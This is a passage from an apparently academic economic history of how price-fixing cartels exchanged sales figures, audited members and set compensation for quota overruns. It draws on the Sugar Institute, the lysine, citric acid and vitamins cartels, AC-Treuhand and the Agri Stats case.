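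The large refiners nevertheless had good reasons to belong to the Institute and to report their production and deliveries. They had more to gain from high prices than the small firms. A refiner that was not cheating also wanted the others to know it, and the large firms may have thought that production and delivery figures would prove it. Genesove and Mullin suggest that the large refiners may also have wanted the totals, because each could subtract its own figures to see how much the small firms were producing, which would help it set its price. They found nothing in the notes to confirm this.

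In a comment on the study, the economist Margaret Levenstein asked whether the refiners' failure to share sales figures had affected their collusion. If it hadn't, she wrote, economists might have to revise their ideas about how much firms need to know to collude. The refiners could still estimate total sales from production and deliveries, though only after a delay, and invoices and brokers' stories came up at their meetings.

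### Code letters and totals

Refiners sent the Institute figures that they would not have shown to one another, so they had to be able to trust its staff. The staff copied each refiner's figures onto a standard form that carried a code letter instead of the refiner's name, and members normally received only totals. Genesove and Mullin found no sign that any refiner's report ever leaked. An economics professor once got hold of an annual report, and members were upset enough to take the matter to the Executive Committee, even though the report contained only totals.

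The refiners may also have used totals for legal reasons. In 1921 the Supreme Court had outlawed an exchange in which hardwood producers saw the price and buyer of each other's sales, but in 1925 it accepted one in which makers of maple flooring received summaries. Legal caution was probably not the only reason, because the Institute did circulate each refiner's figures separately on one subject.

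### Undelivered contracts

By August 1929, the Institute's Enforcement Committee was collecting reports on how much sugar each refiner still had to deliver. The Institute's rules gave customers 30 days to take the sugar they had ordered. The contract fixed only the quantity and the basis price. The customer chose the grades of sugar shortly before delivery, and until then the refiners called the contract "unspecified." Each refiner was supposed to report its unspecified and undelivered contracts for every move.

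The other refiners wanted to know which firm was letting its customers wait, so a total would have been almost useless here. If a firm still had a large balance as the thirtieth day approached, it either lacked the capacity to deliver in time or was not pressing its customers. The others could then threaten to give their own customers more time.

Some refiners at first refused to supply figures on their contracts, but the refusals stopped after the others withheld their own or threatened to. The same threat had failed with sales figures, probably because American had little use for the others' figures. But each refiner needed its rivals' contract reports to decide how strictly to treat its own customers. Even Hershey, the non-member in Cuba, sometimes supplied its figures through its broker, who asked for the Institute's in return.

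The contract reports also produced the only known case of deliberate misreporting. In January 1930, before a meeting of the Enforcement Committee, National's representative took Place and a member of the Institute's staff aside. He said he had definite evidence that other refiners were reporting contracts as specified when the customers had not specified them. He said National would therefore stop reporting its own contracts and would no longer force its customers to take delivery. Place had heard similar rumours and thought a "showdown" was necessary.

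At the meeting, American and Spreckels admitted that they had large undelivered balances with the grocery chain A&P. The chain had sent them "dummy" instructions, which named the grades but were meant to be cancelled later. Both refiners had counted these contracts as specified, which made it look as if the sugar would soon leave their warehouses when A&P was getting extra time. National had refused similar instructions and reported its A&P contracts as unspecified. It repeated that it would withhold its figures, but a week later it agreed to resume reporting, on the understanding that all refiners would make "honest" reports. The notes record no other penalty.

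The scheme was easy to discover because A&P had tried it on several refiners and one of them, National, refused. National knew exactly what A&P was asking for and could guess what the others had done when their reports showed no such balances. American and Spreckels also had genuine documents from A&P, so their reports were false only because they knew A&P would cancel the instructions. In a few other cases, refiners misclassified contracts through an honest misunderstanding.

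Genesove and Mullin were surprised to find no false reports of production, deliveries or sales. They suggest that some people will refuse to answer a question but will not lie. They also point out that a false figure would have had to agree with what brokers and customers knew and with the refiner's purchases of raw sugar. The veto probably helped too, because a refiner that wanted to keep its sales secret could decline to report them, as American did, instead of inventing a number.

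The refiners came to see the veto as a mistake. In August 1933 they proposed a new code under a New Deal law, the Agricultural Adjustment Act. It would have let their board demand any report relevant to the code from any refiner, and claim damages from one that refused. To protect the large firms, it required any change to the code to have the support of refiners with at least two-thirds of the market and of a majority of the directors. The Secretary of Agriculture rejected the proposal because it did too little for consumers. A 1935 draft for a wider sugar association set the damages at 25 cents per hundred pounds of sugar, about half of a refiner's variable profit, but the refiners never put it into effect.

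### Quotas and individual figures in the 1990s

The lysine, citric acid and vitamins cartels gave each member a quota. Total sales could not show which members had exceeded their quotas, so members told one another their individual sales, which the sugar refiners had never been willing to do.

Levenstein and Suslow found that the great majority of the 41 cartels in their study regularly exchanged sales volumes, while members discussed prices at meetings or over the phone. Sales volumes help expose cheating because a firm can hide a discount in many ways, but its tonnage rises if the discount wins business. A few cartels shared more than sales volumes. Producers of methionine, an amino acid for animal feed, also exchanged figures on their raw materials, their capacity and how much of it they were using, which let the other members tell when a firm was preparing to sell more.

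The table gives the lysine and citric acid allocations that Harrington and Skrzypacz report. The citric acid producers based their shares on average sales over the previous three years.

| Cartel | Member | Overall allocation | Allocation in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysine, 1992 | Ajinomoto | 73,500 tons | 34,000 tons |
| Lysine, 1992 | ADM | 48,000 tons | 5,000 tons |
| Lysine, 1992 | Kyowa | 37,000 tons | 8,000 tons |
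| Lysine, 1992 | Sewon | 20,500 tons | 13,500 tons |
| Lysine, 1992 | Cheil | 6,000 tons | 5,000 tons |
| Citric acid, 1991 | Haarmann & Reimer | 32.0% | not given |
| Citric acid, 1991 | ADM | 26.3% | not given |
| Citric acid, 1991 | Jungbunzlauer | 23.0% | not given |
| Citric acid, 1991 | Hoffmann-La Roche | 13.7% | not given |
| Citric acid, 1991 | Cerestar Bioproducts | 5.0% | not given |

The lysine tonnages come from the July 1992 proposal, which the Asian producers failed to agree on. Cheil wanted 15,000 tons instead of 6,000, and Sewon wanted to divide the market in proportion to the previous year's sales. The five amounts in the European column total 65,500 tons, although the European Commission describes them as a division of 58,000. The United States' *Information*, a formal charge against Cheil, dates the price fixing from about June 1992 and the allocation of sales volumes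 from later in the conspiracy. Cerestar joined the citric acid cartel only in May 1992, so it can't have agreed to a 5 percent quota in 1991.

### Lysine scorecards

The lysine producers copied their reporting system from the citric acid cartel through ADM, which belonged to both cartels. At their first meeting with ADM, in June 1992, the producers asked how to keep track of quotas, and ADM explained that citric acid firms had formal and informal ways of following each other's sales. In May 1993, ADM told Ajinomoto that it reported its citric acid sales to a trade association every month. It said the lysine producers could report theirs to Ajinomoto, which would then tell each member the others' results.

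They adopted the plan in Tokyo in December 1993, when ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa accepted quotas and Sewon accepted one conditionally. According to the European Commission, ADM warned the others "to watch their telephones and to be very careful" when they sent in their figures. Cheil had stayed away because it wanted a larger quota. It agreed to report in March 1994, when the others offered it 17,000 tons.

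Harrington and Skrzypacz describe how each firm telephoned or mailed its sales every month to Kanji Mimoto, a manager in Ajinomoto's feed additives division. Mimoto entered the figures in a spreadsheet he called a scorecard, which the members received at their quarterly meetings. The cartel used no code letters or independent staff, and Ajinomoto, which kept the record, was also the largest member.

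Because members reported their sales monthly, the others could object before the end of the year. In May 1994 Ajinomoto complained that Sewon had already sold too much for that point in the year under its annual quota of 34,000 tons. That quota would have allowed about 11,300 tons by the end of April. Sewon replied that its quota was 37,000 tons, which would have allowed about 12,300, because the others had not met its conditions for accepting the lower figure. Sewon's reported sales couldn't resolve this disagreement over its quota.

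In August 1994 Sewon demanded 50,000 tons for the following year, and by October it had stopped reporting its sales. Sewon's silence differed from Colonial's in the sugar case because Sewon was withdrawing from the quota scheme and had openly told the others that it intended to sell more. In November Ajinomoto persuaded it to resume, and in January 1995 Sewon promised to keep reporting every month, though it still rejected its quota. When the members compared figures in April, Sewon was over its 1995 share, and the others protested strongly. Sewon evidently preferred to exceed its quota openly, perhaps because high sales supported its claim to a larger one.

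### Who reports last

In the citric acid cartel, each firm reported its monthly sales to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, who compiled them and telephoned the results to the members. When ADM described the system to Ajinomoto, it mentioned a trade association instead. Both accounts may refer to the same arrangement, since Levenstein and Suslow record that the citric acid producers used their association as a cover for cartel meetings.

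The other four firms sent in their figures before Hoffmann-La Roche added its own, as Harrington and Skrzypacz mention in a footnote. The order could matter because the quotas were market shares, though they treat it as a small departure from their model, in which all firms report at once. A firm with a quota of 13.7 percent does not know how many tons it may report until it knows how much the others sold. If the other four report 10,000 tons in total, the last firm can match its quota exactly by reporting 1,587 tons, which is 13.7 percent of the combined 11,587. A firm that reports earlier has to guess. Hoffmann-La Roche was therefore in the best position to file a false report that looked like perfect compliance. There is no evidence that it did so, and outside auditors checked the figures.

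In the vitamin D3 cartel, the firm that organised the meeting disclosed its own sales for the past six or twelve months first, and the others followed. They then estimated the future size of the market together, compared their sales with their targets, and set quotas for the next period. D3 was one of the least organised vitamin cartels. In most of the others, including those for vitamins A and E, the firms exchanged regional and national sales figures every month. At quarterly meetings they compared these figures with their quotas and adjusted later sales to bring each firm back to its share.

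The five zinc phosphate producers could check each other's sales figures against their combined total. Each firm sent its monthly sales to a trade association, which lawfully sent back the sum. The firms then met in secret and told each other their individual sales. If one firm gave the others a lower figure than it had given the association, the five figures would not add up to the association's total. A firm could still avoid detection by giving the same false figure to the association and the other firms.

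### How often to report

Some theorists have argued that frequent reports can weaken a cartel. A model by the economist Olivier Compte, discussed by Levenstein and Suslow, implies that a cheating firm could use the reports to see how its cheating affects the market and adjust it to avoid suspicion. None of the 41 cartels seems to have worried about this, and several began reporting more often. The plasterboard producers exchanged figures annually at first, then every six months and finally every quarter, and the vitamin B5 producers went from quarterly to monthly reports. They apparently thought the benefit of catching a cheating firm sooner outweighed any help the figures gave it.

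The right interval also depended on how fast a firm could win business by cheating. In some industries sellers announced prices to their customers only once or twice a year, and in others prices changed all the time. Steel beam producers updated their order figures every week but their delivery figures only every quarter. The sugar refiners had disagreed over this distinction between orders and deliveries, which matters because orders reveal a secret discount before the goods have moved.

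### How accurate the figures were

Lysine and citric acid producers had more reason to lie than sugar refiners, because a producer that reported sales above its quota might have to buy product from the members that had sold too little. Harrington and Skrzypacz mention a few reports of lysine producers understating their sales for this reason. Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the other firms "misleading" figures. Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecards, hid some of its tonnage from the auditors.

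Cheil's statement is weak evidence because the company was defending itself against a fine. It also claimed that it had never intended to keep to its quota. A firm facing a fine benefits from appearing to have deceived the cartel, whether or not it did. But the claim is plausible, because Cheil was expanding its capacity to more than twice its quota.

The evidence is better for the carbonless paper cartel, because the Commission compared the sales figures that producers had exchanged at one meeting with information on their real sales and concluded that the figures were accurate. The cartel had more than ten members and met about five times a year, and the comparison does not show whether the figures exchanged at other meetings were accurate.

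## Auditors and other outside checks

The Commission could test the carbonless paper producers' figures because it had the legal power to demand their records, a power the producers did not have over one another. A cartel that wants to check its members' reports has to persuade them to open their books to someone, and then relies on what that person can find.

### What an invoice can prove

Harrington and Skrzypacz point out in a footnote that a firm can prove it made a sale but can't prove that it made no others. If the other members doubt a reported sale, the firm can show them the invoice or name the customer so they can ask. A firm can hide a sale by withholding the invoice or leaving names off the customer list it hands over.

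Suppose a member with a quota of 20,000 tons sells 23,000 tons in 46 shipments of 500 tons each. It reports 20,000 tons and gives the auditor 40 invoices. All 40 are genuine, and every customer named on them will confirm the purchase. If the firm had instead sold 18,000 tons and reported 20,000, it would have to forge four invoices, and a call to any of the four customers could expose it.

Audits catch overstatement more easily than concealment, but members of a quota cartel mostly want to conceal sales, because they may have to compensate other members for any excess. They gain from overstatement mainly when negotiating quotas. Where quotas followed past sales, as in citric acid, a firm could have obtained a larger share by inflating its past figures. Invoices are good evidence for detecting such inflation.

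An auditor can look for unreported sales by starting with a firm's production instead of its invoices, because the firm can't sell what it hasn't made, bought or taken from stock. This method suited sugar refining well. According to Genesove and Mullin, refiners needed about 107 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined, and the ratio hardly changed for decades. A refiner that melted 107,000 tons of raw sugar in a year should therefore have had about 100,000 tons of refined sugar to account for. If it reported deliveries of 90,000 tons, the auditor could ask to see the other 10,000 in its warehouses. To hide the extra sales, the refiner would also have to falsify its purchases or stocks. The auditor still has to know about every supplier and warehouse, though.

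### Investigators and accountants in the sugar trade

The Sugar Institute used outside checks mainly to enforce its Code of Ethics. On 9 May 1929 its Enforcement Committee obtained authority to hire investigators to follow up complaints, and engaged two firms, Proudfoot-Chinal and the Bishop Agency. Officially, the investigators were looking for brokers and customers with an interest in warehouses, but Genesove and Mullin think everyone understood the task more broadly.

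Later that month Colonial told the board that refiners should be willing to "throw their books open" whenever someone alleged a violation of the Code. The other refiners agreed, but they saw no need for a resolution because no refiner had ever failed to supply full information. The Institute therefore relied on its members' goodwill and had no right to inspect anything.

Genesove and Mullin found no sign that anyone audited a refiner's report of its production, deliveries or sales. The Institute audited only refiners' consignment stocks, the sugar they kept in warehouses near their customers. Genesove and Mullin nevertheless suggest that the possibility of an audit helped keep the statistical reports accurate. The threat can't have been very strong, since a refiner could have refused to be audited.

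The refiners had difficulty finding an investigator they all accepted as neutral. In the summer of 1929 an Institute employee named Patterson reported that the Webster Grocery Company was affiliated with warehouses, which the rules forbade for sugar buyers. Godchaux, which supplied Webster, disputed his findings, and the Enforcement Committee agreed to have Proudfoot-Chinal investigate again. In September someone proposed Patterson for a wider investigation of warehouses. Godchaux's representative replied that he would never let Patterson into the firm's offices again, and called him "inefficient, biased, and liable to make unsupported accusations."

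Other directors defended Patterson, but the Institute gave the work to an outside firm. It explained that investigating warehouses throughout the country required a national agency, and that Proudfoot-Chinal was too small. It is unclear whether Patterson was biased, and Godchaux had a customer to protect. But Patterson needed the refiners' permission to see their records, so one hostile refiner could make him much less useful.

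Outsiders were easier to accept as neutral, but they lacked expertise in the sugar trade. When the Institute hired the accountants Haskins and Sells to audit consignment stocks, the firm admitted at the outset that it had no experience with that type of audit. The refiners had employees with that experience, but the Institute didn't use them, presumably because a refiner would not have trusted a rival's employee to count its sugar.

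Genesove and Mullin compare this with the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that a company's own auditors do better than outside ones. Head office has a legal right to see a division's records, and the division's staff cooperate more readily with colleagues than with an outsider, because helping an outsider might seem disloyal. The Institute had to do without both advantages because neutrality was more important to it.

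Even a neutral and competent auditor would have lacked authority, because each refiner agreed to audits case by case and could withdraw its consent. Godchaux had agreed to let the Institute audit its stocks only if Colonial submitted to a similar audit. In November 1929 it refused, arguing that Colonial had not really done so because the Institute did not know where Colonial was storing its sugar. Place's notes record no other refusal of this kind.

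Godchaux also had a point about the audit. Accountants could count the bags in every warehouse that Colonial had declared, but they could not establish that way that Colonial had no others. The Institute required refiners to give notice before using a new warehouse, but a refiner hiding sugar from the auditors would not have given it.

### The audit powers of the 1933 code

The code that the refiners proposed to the government in August 1933 would have let their board audit refiners without their consent. The board could have hired public accountants to make "periodic checks or audits of refiners' books and records" and find out whether each refiner was observing the code. No refiner could have limited the inspection to its consignment stocks or made its cooperation depend on what Colonial did.

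The refiners also proposed penalties for blocking an audit. The code was to be a binding contract, and a refiner that broke it would owe liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance so that nobody has to prove the actual loss. This suited audits because the other refiners could hardly have calculated what they lost by not seeing a rival's books. The code also called on the government to license every refiner, and an offender could lose its licence. Both penalties were stronger than expulsion from the Institute, which Genesove and Mullin doubt was a credible threat.

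These powers would have directly addressed Godchaux's refusal. They would have done less to ensure that the accountants were competent, although regular audits might have given them the experience that Haskins and Sells lacked. Access to a refiner's books also would not have revealed a sale that the refiner had left out.

We can't tell how well the audits would have worked, because the Secretary of Agriculture rejected the code. The refiners kept the board's stronger powers in their 1935 draft and in a 1936 draft for a reorganised Institute, but they abandoned both. Genesove and Mullin read the drafts as a sign of what the refiners had learned from the Institute's weaknesses. But in 1933 the refiners had also begun to expect the government to relax the antitrust laws for them and even to enforce their rules. A secret cartel can also write damages into its agreement, but it can't go to court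 to collect them.

### Swiss auditors and hidden lysine

The citric acid cartel had independent Swiss auditors check its members' reported sales. This gave the other four firms some protection against Hoffmann-La Roche, which reported last. Harrington and Skrzypacz mention no false report that the auditors caught. The members may have reported honestly because they expected a check, or the auditors may have missed false reports.

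Other cartels also favored Swiss auditors, perhaps partly because Switzerland is outside the European Union, so the Commission's inspectors could not search an auditor's office there.

The lysine cartel also used auditors, but Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons of lysine from them. That was almost 5 percent of the 73,500 tons that the 1992 proposal would have allotted to Ajinomoto, and more than half of the 6,000 tons it would have allotted to Cheil. At a dollar a pound, the hidden lysine would have sold for nearly $8 million.

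One of Ajinomoto's internal memos read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business," which suggests that the company meant to pass off lysine it had sold as lysine used within its own group. If so, an auditor who compared production with sales might have found nothing missing, because the 1,000 tons would have had a recorded destination. The auditor would have had to trace the lysine to Thailand and find out what the business there did with it.

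Harrington and Skrzypacz treat an audit as a noisy signal, meaning that its result depends on the firm's true sales but also on chance and on how well the firm hides those sales. An audit can still help a cartel, because a firm that might be caught has less to gain from lying. How much it helps depends on the size of the payments at stake and on what else keeps firms in the agreement. Harrington and Skrzypacz leave open how a cartel should best combine audits with self-reports.

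Harrington and Skrzypacz add that outside audits were not typical, and that they knew of no documented independent auditor in a domestic US cartel. Twelve years earlier, however, Genesove and Mullin had described how the Sugar Institute hired an outside accounting firm, Haskins and Sells, to audit American refiners' stocks. The firm counted sugar that the refiners had not yet delivered, whereas Harrington and Skrzypacz were discussing audits of reported sales. The Institute is therefore a counterexample only if their remark covers any independent audit.

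### AC-Treuhand

Some European cartels hired a single firm to collect their figures and run their meetings. The best documented is AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy that also had lawful clients, including professional associations and non-profit organisations. The European Court of Justice's judgment in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) lists among the firm's services collecting market data, presenting statistics and auditing the reported figures "at the premises of the participants." An auditor who visits a company can ask for records it did not send, though the company still decides what to keep on the premises.

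AC-Treuhand worked for the organic peroxides cartel, whose members made chemicals used in producing plastics and rubber. Harrington and Skrzypacz list this cartel among those that based payments between members on reported sales, so a producer could save money by filing a false report. AC-Treuhand also served two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives that protect plastics from heat. The tin stabiliser cartel ran from 1987 to 2000, and the cartel in epoxidised soybean oil and esters ran from 1991 to 2000. The Commission held AC-Treuhand liable for its part in both from December 1993.

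The heat stabiliser producers fixed prices and divided the market through sales quotas. AC-Treuhand organised and actively took part in a number of their meetings. It collected sales data and supplied it to the producers, offered to mediate when they quarrelled, and encouraged them to compromise. The Court's summary of this work does not mention audits, so the firm's general list of services does not prove that it inspected these producers' books.

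AC-Treuhand had an advantage over Patterson and Ajinomoto's manager Mimoto because it had little reason to favour any one producer. It sold no stabilisers, and the producers paid for its services as a group. But it had a reason to keep the cartels going, since it would lose its fees if they ended. An auditor in that position might prefer to settle a discrepancy quietly rather than report it and risk breaking up the agreement.

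The Commission first held AC-Treuhand liable in December 2003, in the organic peroxides case. It accepted that penalising a consultancy in this role was somewhat new. The fine was only symbolic, according to Noerr's *European Court of Justice* (2015). In November 2009 the Commission fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 for each of the two heat stabiliser cartels. It normally calculates a fine starting from the firm's sales in the market concerned, but AC-Treuhand had none. According to Norton Rose Fulbright (2015), the Court accepted that the Commission could set a lump sum instead.

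AC-Treuhand argued that EU law prohibited agreements that restrict competition, and that only the producers had made such an agreement. It did not compete with them or supply them, and it had not given up any commercial freedom. It also argued that in the 1990s it could not have foreseen a fine, because no court had yet ruled against a consultancy for such work. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Wahl, recommended ruling in its favour.

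The Court nevertheless dismissed the appeal on 22 October 2015. It found nothing in the wording of the law that limited the prohibition to firms active in the affected market. It reasoned that if consultancies were exempt, the authorities could not stop them from actively helping a cartel. It also found that AC-Treuhand's services were not peripheral, because their purpose was to help the producers fix prices and divide the market, and AC-Treuhand knew this. In a statement reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Antitrust* (2015), the Commission stressed that the service agreement itself was illegal and that the Court had never before ruled on facilitating cartels.

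The ruling concerned a firm that helped "in full knowledge of the relevant facts." An accountant who checks sales figures without knowing about the quotas is in a different position. Ignorance isn't a complete defence, however, because under the case law the Court cited, a firm can be liable if it meant to contribute to the common plan and could reasonably have foreseen what the others were doing. A cartel's auditor might escape a fine if it knew very little about the scheme, but then it wouldn't know enough to look for hidden sales.

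It is unclear how far this has deterred others. The fines totalled €348,000 for more than six years' work on each of two cartels. Wolters Kluwer's *EU's highest court confirms liability of cartel facilitators* also notes that AC-Treuhand and its predecessor, Fides Trust, had been involved in numerous cases.

### Agri Stats

Most cartel members in the 1990s compiled their own sales reports. Agri Stats, an Indiana company sued by the US government, collects data from competing meat processors in a more intrusive way. According to the Justice Department, it takes prices, output and costs directly from the processors' accounting systems, standardizes them and sends the results back in detailed reports.

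The Justice Department alleged in its *Complaint*, filed in September 2023, that processors sent Agri Stats their data every week and that Agri Stats audited the data before compiling its reports. A processor also needs its accounts to bill customers and run its business, so leaving a sale out of them would be awkward. It could still keep a second set of books, so collecting data directly from a processor's accounts makes sales harder to hide but does not prove that there were no others.

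According to the Justice Department, the participating processors accounted for more than 90 percent of US sales of broiler chickens, 80 percent of pork and 90 percent of turkey. The department alleged that they used the reports to raise prices and coordinate output. The Poultry Site's *US DOJ files meat industry antitrust case against Agri Stats* (2023) quotes the department's claim that the data were only "loosely anonymized" and reports an allegation that in January 2010 Tyson Foods told its sales staff to use the data in negotiations. Restaurants and grocery chains could not get the reports.

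Agri Stats denied the allegations. Its lawyer said its comparisons of processors' performance helped keep production costs and consumer prices low. Processors could have used the same figures both to find waste in their own plants and to see what their rivals charged, so we can't tell their purpose from the fact that they paid for accurate data. The Justice Department also didn't describe any quotas or compensation between processors when it announced a settlement. Without compensation, a processor would have had less reason to hide sales than Ajinomoto had, and an audit may have served mainly to correct errors.

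The government proposed the settlement on 7 May 2026. There was no trial, and no party admitted anything (Mondaq, *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*). Clough (2026) reported on 11 September that a federal court in Minnesota had given final approval (*DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*). No court has therefore decided whether the government's allegations were true, so Agri Stats is not a proven case of an independent auditor in a domestic US cartel.

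Private plaintiffs had also sued. In August 2026 a judge cancelled a trial over pork prices after Agri Stats, the last remaining defendant, settled in principle (Koenig 2026, *Agri Stats Deals Close Out Pork Trial*). In the turkey litigation, direct buyers received final approval of settlements worth roughly $90 million with a group of six producers and Agri Stats (Wood 2026, *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals*).

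Under the government's settlement, Agri Stats can keep collecting data, but it must stop providing its sales reports to processors and stop reporting production, costs and labour for individual companies or plants. Mondaq reports that the company may still circulate some aggregated sales data, without ranking the contributors or revealing their identities or number. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and 90 days old if they reflect production decisions. A processor trying to catch a rival cutting prices would therefore learn of the cut late and probably couldn't tell which rival had made it.

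Agri Stats must also sell most of its information to any interested US buyer of meat on reasonable terms. For seven years, it must report to a monitor whom the Justice Department selects and the court approves. Unlike the Sugar Institute's accountants, the monitor can rely on a court order. Critics thought the terms too weak. *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quoted an antitrust attorney who predicted even higher meat prices. Agri Stats' president said in a statement to the Associated Press that the company's work would make chicken more affordable (*Trump administration settles meatpacking antitrust case*, 2026).

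## Compensation between members over and under quota

Once a cartel knows that a member has sold too much, it needs a way to take back the gain. The sugar refiners mostly matched each other's violations, and they had no quotas from which to calculate a debt. In a cartel with quotas, members could convert each ton sold above or below quota into a sum that one owed another.

### The steel agreement of 1926

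The International Steel Agreement of 1926 put its compensation rates in writing. Steelmakers in Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar Territory divided crude steel production among themselves, and Germany had the largest quota, 40.45 percent. According to the articles of the agreement that Harrington and Skrzypacz quote, the cartel determined each country's production every month. A country that exceeded its quota for the quarter paid $4 per excess ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short received $2 from the fund per missing ton.

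Suppose one country produces 10,000 tons over its quota and another produces 10,000 tons under. The first pays $40,000 into the common fund, the second receives $20,000 from it, and $20,000 stays in the fund. Overproduction is then profitable only if the extra steel earns more than $4 a ton over cost. The country under its quota recovers its whole loss only if it would have made a profit of $2 a ton or less on the steel it didn't produce.

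The fund would have needed its surplus in a slump, because the cartel estimated total production in advance and most countries could fall short in the same quarter. If one country were 10,000 tons over its quota and the others were 30,000 tons under theirs, the fund would take in $40,000 and owe $60,000.

Harrington and Skrzypacz describe this as monitoring of sales, but the article they quote applies to production. A country that made steel and stored it therefore paid the same fine as one that sold it. This made cheating harder to hide, because a steelworks can conceal a sale more easily than it can conceal a working furnace.

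Within months the German members threatened to leave. *The Iron Pact* (1927), a report from Paris in the Otago Daily Times, said that they withdrew their resignations in February 1927 after the cartel revised the quotas. Germany would apparently pay less into the compensation fund, and it promised to limit its exports to France. The fund was evidently part of the quarrel, and the cartel could fine Germany, its largest member, only as long as Germany would rather pay than leave.

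### Buy-ins and buy-backs

The lysine and citric acid producers used purchases as compensation. Under the lysine cartel's "guaranteed buy-ins," a member that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from members that had sold less. The citric acid producers had the same rule and called it a "buy-back." The European Commission explains that a member that exceeded its quota in one year had to make its purchases the next year.

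Suppose firm A sells 1,000 tons more than its quota and firm B sells 1,000 tons less. The next year, A buys 1,000 tons from B at the cartel's price and delivers them to its own customers. A then produces 1,000 tons less than it otherwise would and B produces 1,000 tons more, so B earns the profit it missed and A gives up the profit on the same quantity. A can't avoid this loss by producing as much as usual and selling B's tons as well, because it would then exceed its quota again.

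The size of the debt depends on how the cartel defines its quotas. When quotas are fixed tonnages, as in the steel agreement, the members' total excess need not equal their total shortfall. The two are always equal when quotas are shares of the members' combined sales. The citric acid producers started with tonnages in March 1991 and changed to shares two months later. They also checked sales by region, but members had to comply only with their worldwide quotas, so a firm could oversell in Europe without owing anything if it sold less elsewhere.

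### Why compensation was better than a price war

Compensation gave cartels a punishment that hurt only the overseller. In the opening example, a year-long price war would cost the five chemical firms $40 million, and the four that kept to the agreement would bear $32 million of it. If the overseller instead pays those four the $2.5 million they lost, the payment costs the group as a whole nothing.

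Compensation also corrects accidental overselling and underselling. A firm may exceed its quota because a large customer had a good year or a rival's plant broke down. Under a compensation rule, the other members don't have to decide whether it cheated, because the debt depends only on the sales figures. The sugar refiners, by contrast, spent whole meetings discussing the reasons for a late delivery. A firm that accidentally oversells one year and undersells another pays compensation for the first and receives it for the second.

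A price war would have been especially wasteful in citric acid in 1991. Two of the four producers were close to their quotas, one was far above, and ADM was far below. A war to punish the producer above its quota would also have hurt the other three. The imbalance may not have come from cheating, since ADM had bought its citric acid business only in December 1990 and had to meet a quota based on sales from 1988 to 1990.

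### The 7,000 tons that Haarmann & Reimer owed ADM

The citric acid producers first had enough figures to compare sales with quotas when they met in Brussels on 14 November 1991. ADM was far below its quota, and Haarmann & Reimer was above its own by a similar amount. According to a statement quoted by the European Commission, Haarmann & Reimer "needed to buy" 7,000 tons from ADM by the end of the year. This concerned the members, because they had introduced monthly reports partly to avoid the need for year-end compensation.

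They discussed the matter again in January 1992, but when they met in Jerusalem on 19 May, Haarmann & Reimer was still reluctant to pay. The chairman, Hoffmann-La Roche's head of vitamins marketing, told Haarmann & Reimer that compensation was an essential part of the agreement and that refusing to pay would undermine the trust that kept the cartel together. He then left the two firms to work out a solution. They met repeatedly and completed most of the transaction in the second half of 1992, about a year after the debt first came up.

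ADM calculated that Haarmann & Reimer eventually bought almost 7,200 tons. Haarmann & Reimer told the Commission that the purchases were insignificant, at less than 2 percent of its average annual sales. It must have spread the purchases over several years to get that figure, because 7,200 tons would be 2 percent of annual sales only if the company sold 360,000 tons a year, almost half of the roughly 750,000 tons used worldwide. The Commission replied that even small purchases showed how hard the members had worked to maintain their quotas.

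The members did not always require compensation. In November 1992 they agreed that nobody would owe anything for that year because the differences were small. In other cases they bargained hard over how much an overseller had to buy. Compensation also didn't remove the imbalance between members. ADM had the largest shortfall throughout 1991 to 1994, and Haarmann & Reimer had the largest excess.

When members compensated each other in goods, they could also argue about quality. In 1994 Cerestar shipped 900 tons to Jungbunzlauer, which rejected most of it as substandard and kept only 96 tons. The complaint may have been genuine, but it also spared Jungbunzlauer most of the purchase. Cerestar had more success with Haarmann & Reimer, which bought 702 tons of citric acid and 126 tons of a citric acid salt from it in 1994 and 1995.

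Jungbunzlauer later denied that the cartel had introduced a compensation system. It said that at the founding meeting in March 1991 the members had agreed only to report their sales, and that in Jerusalem they had merely told the firms furthest from their quotas to make separate arrangements. The Commission rejected this argument, finding that members had accepted the principle of compensation from the start and that they all knew they would lose whatever they gained by overselling.

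Jungbunzlauer was defending itself against a fine, but the history of the 7,000 tons gives its claim some support. Haarmann & Reimer knew in November 1991 what it owed, but paid only after the chairman's intervention and months of bargaining. A firm that expects to negotiate its debt down has less reason to avoid overselling than one that must pay for every excess ton.

### How the vitamins producers adjusted

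The European Commission's vitamins decision describes how producers of vitamins A and E corrected departures from their quotas in two stages. They tracked cumulative sales during the year, and a member ahead of its quota had to "slow down" its sales so that the others could catch up. If it was still substantially ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the members that were behind. Slowing down avoided this purchase, but the member had to turn customers away or charge them more.

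The producers also used purchases to compensate a member that had obeyed the cartel's limits. In 1994, demand for vitamin E for human consumption rose quickly, and Rhône-Poulenc needed to sell more vitamin E for animal feed to keep its 16 percent of the whole market. The others agreed that it could have up to 21 percent of the feed market, and that they would buy the difference from it if its overall share was still below 16 percent. Hoffmann-La Roche made such purchases in 1996 and 1997, and BASF made them in 1997, under this agreement rather than as a penalty for cheating.

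Compensation arrangements differed among the other vitamin cartels. For beta-carotene, a food colouring, Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF agreed that a firm over its quota would buy from the other to compensate. The folic acid producers could also use compensation, but they were mostly on target by the end of the year. The vitamin B5 producers had no formal scheme. The Japanese producer Daiichi said that Hoffmann-La Roche complained when Daiichi exceeded its quota but in practice tolerated an excess of up to 2 percent.

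The vitamin C producers had a longer dispute. In 1992 the Japanese firm Takeda sold 104 percent of its quota, while Hoffmann-La Roche sold 95.6 percent, BASF 88.5 percent and the German firm Merck 85.6 percent. According to a note on one of BASF's planning documents, Takeda's excess had to lead to compensation in 1993. Takeda argued that the cartel should instead reduce the quotas of firms that had not tried hard enough to meet them.

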